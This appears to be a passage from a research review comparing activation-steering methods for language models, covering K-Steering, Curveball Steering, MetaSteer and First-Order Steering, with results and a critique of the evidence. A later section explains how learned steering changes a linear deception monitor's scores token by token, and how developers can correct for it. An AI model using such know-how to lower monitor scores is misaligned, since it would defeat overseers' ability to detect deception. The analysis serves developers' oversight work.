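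In the *ORBIT* experiments, K-Steering scored below contrastive activation addition in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The retest may have been unfair to K-Steering, because its classifier had half as many units per hidden layer as in the original and trained for 5 passes over the data instead of 30, and the search for the steering strength stopped at 32 instead of about 1,000. In Qwen2.5 7B, both the scores and the coherence stayed almost exactly at the unsteered level, which would be expected if the steering were too weak.

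*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) moves activations along curves. The method gives each activation h coordinates φ(h), using a form of principal component analysis that considers products of h's entries as well as the entries themselves. It moves these coordinates in a straight line, in the direction from one class average to the other, then converts the result back into an activation and restores the part of h that the conversion loses. The resulting change to h has a length and direction that depend on the starting activation.

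Their evidence that activations need curved paths is weak. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few numbers, then divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They interpret ratios well above 1 as evidence of curvature, but a decoder that stretched a flat space by a factor of 5 would give a ratio of 5 without any curvature. More convincingly, they found that different clusters of activations for the same concept had different difference-of-means directions.

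Raval and colleagues tested curved steering on eight attributes in two models. It had a larger effect than a fixed vector in 10 of the 16 cases, a smaller effect in 5 and the same effect in 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 points, compared with 16 for the fixed vector, but it raised rudeness by only 26 points, compared with 86 for the fixed vector. The researchers steered with one attribute at a time, so they didn't test whether curved paths combine better than straight ones.

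*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) departs furthest from adding a fixed vector. It adds small trainable matrices to the weights that compute queries, keys, values and outputs in every attention block. It trains these matrices once, on preferred and rejected responses for many concepts, and then keeps them fixed. The model receives the desired concept along with the instruction. Because the changed weights act on whatever text the model is processing, the shift in activations depends on the prompt.

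To compare MetaSteer with fixed directions, Jafari and colleagues averaged its displacements over prompts for each of 150 concepts and measured the cosine between each average and the concept's contrastive vector. The cosines were higher for broad changes, such as switching the language or output format, than for changes such as reframing an argument. A low cosine doesn't show that the concept needs a flexible method, because another fixed vector might match the average displacement perfectly. Averaging also removes the variation between prompts that MetaSteer is meant to provide.

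MetaSteer outperformed prompting on concepts absent from training in all six models tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The comparison used AxBench, which scores how well a response expresses a concept, follows the instruction and stays fluent. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept score was 1.42 with MetaSteer and 0.74 with prompting, but the instruction score was lower, at 1.47 compared with 1.77. The tests used one concept at a time. A model that can follow an unfamiliar concept might also follow an unfamiliar combination, but that would need to be tested separately.

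### An additive competitor

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, keep plain addition and change how they obtain the vectors. They fine-tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of three styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. They multiply adapter k by a strength sₖ and measure how fast the activation changes as sₖ rises from zero. The average over many prompts is the steering vector:

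vₖ = average of ∂h/∂sₖ at s = 0

If turning an adapter up to 0.01 moves the activation by (0.02, −0.01) on average, dividing by 0.01 gives the vector (2, −1). Adding the vectors for different styles combines the styles. This ignores any interaction between the adapters, but later layers can still make the added vectors interact.

Kunda and colleagues tested every combination of the three styles in three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, using a classifier to check whether each requested style was present. On average, the simpler version of their method produced each requested style in 42.6% of responses, compared with 27.4% for contrastive vectors and 30.3% for the best of several non-additive methods. A refined version, designed to keep the model's response to the adapters close to linear, reached 46.4%. But it trains extra weights for each combination of styles, so only the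 simpler version was tested on new combinations.

The averages include responses with only one requested style. Each style occurs alone, in two pairs and in the combination of all three, so a vector that always worked alone but never in combination would score 25%. The averages therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from combining styles better. Most of the lead over contrastive vectors comes from one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where the refined version scored 64.7% and the contrastive vectors 24.5%. In Gemma 4 E2B, the scores were 32.0% and 26.2%, and the model used analogies in only 0.5% of the responses where that style was requested. The baselines ran with settings from their original papers, which may not suit these styles.

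Merging the adapters into the model's weights at every layer worked far better, reaching 79.9%. The vectors acted at only one layer, so this gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by relying on additivity.

The table compares the seven methods on the evidence for combining attributes. "New combinations" means that the method had not trained on attributes together.

| Source | Result against fixed vectors | Attributes at once | Parameters (billions) | New combinations |
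|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORBIT* | Higher in 16 of 18 comparisons | 1–5 | 3–8 | Yes, with strength tuned for each |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Larger shifts in all three traits | 3 | 7–8 | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 61.9% against 52.7% on TruthfulQA | 1–5 | 7–8 | No |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Better originally, worse in a retest | 1–3 | 3–7 | Yes, with strength tuned for each |
| Raval and colleagues | Larger effect in 10 of 16 cases | 1 | 1–4 | Not tested |
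| Jafari and colleagues | Directions compared by cosine | 1 | 1.7–9 | New concepts, one at a time |
| Kunda and colleagues | 42.6% against 27.4% of requested styles | 1–3 | 2–7 | Yes, in the simpler version |

None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, and no experiment measures the interaction with all four conditions at matched doses. The case for replacing addition with other methods is weaker than the headline results suggest. The joint rotation has the broadest evidence, but most of its effect comes from added vectors, and better-chosen fixed vectors also improve on the usual ones.

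### What a learned function costs

A developer can inspect a fixed vector before using it, and the vector shifts the score of a linear monitor at the same layer by the same amount at every token. A gate makes this shift vary from token to token. If the full vector lowers a deception score by 4, a gate of 0.9 at one token lowers it by 3.6, and a gate of 0.05 at the next lowers it by 0.2. The developer can still correct each score by reading the activation before the gated addition. MetaSteer changes attention throughout the model, so the developer needs a second run without the extra weights to get the unsteered activation.

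Learned methods also make it harder to add an attribute. K-Steering needs a new classifier, and MAT-STEER trains all its vectors and gates together. The joint rotation and first-order steering need new data only for the new attribute. Calibration can take a lot of compute for any method that tunes a strength for each combination of attributes, as K-Steering and its additive baseline both did.

Doubling the coefficient of a fixed vector doubles the change to the activation, though the effect on the output may not double. With a learned function, even the change inside the model may not double. In MetaSteer, doubling the strength of the changes to both queries and keys doubles some terms in the attention scores and quadruples another.

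Developers could test whether the flexibility is worth these drawbacks by averaging a method's displacements over many prompts and steering with the average as a fixed vector. If the vector works about as well as the function when both move activations the same distance, they can use the vector instead. Jafari and colleagues have already computed such averages for 150 concepts.
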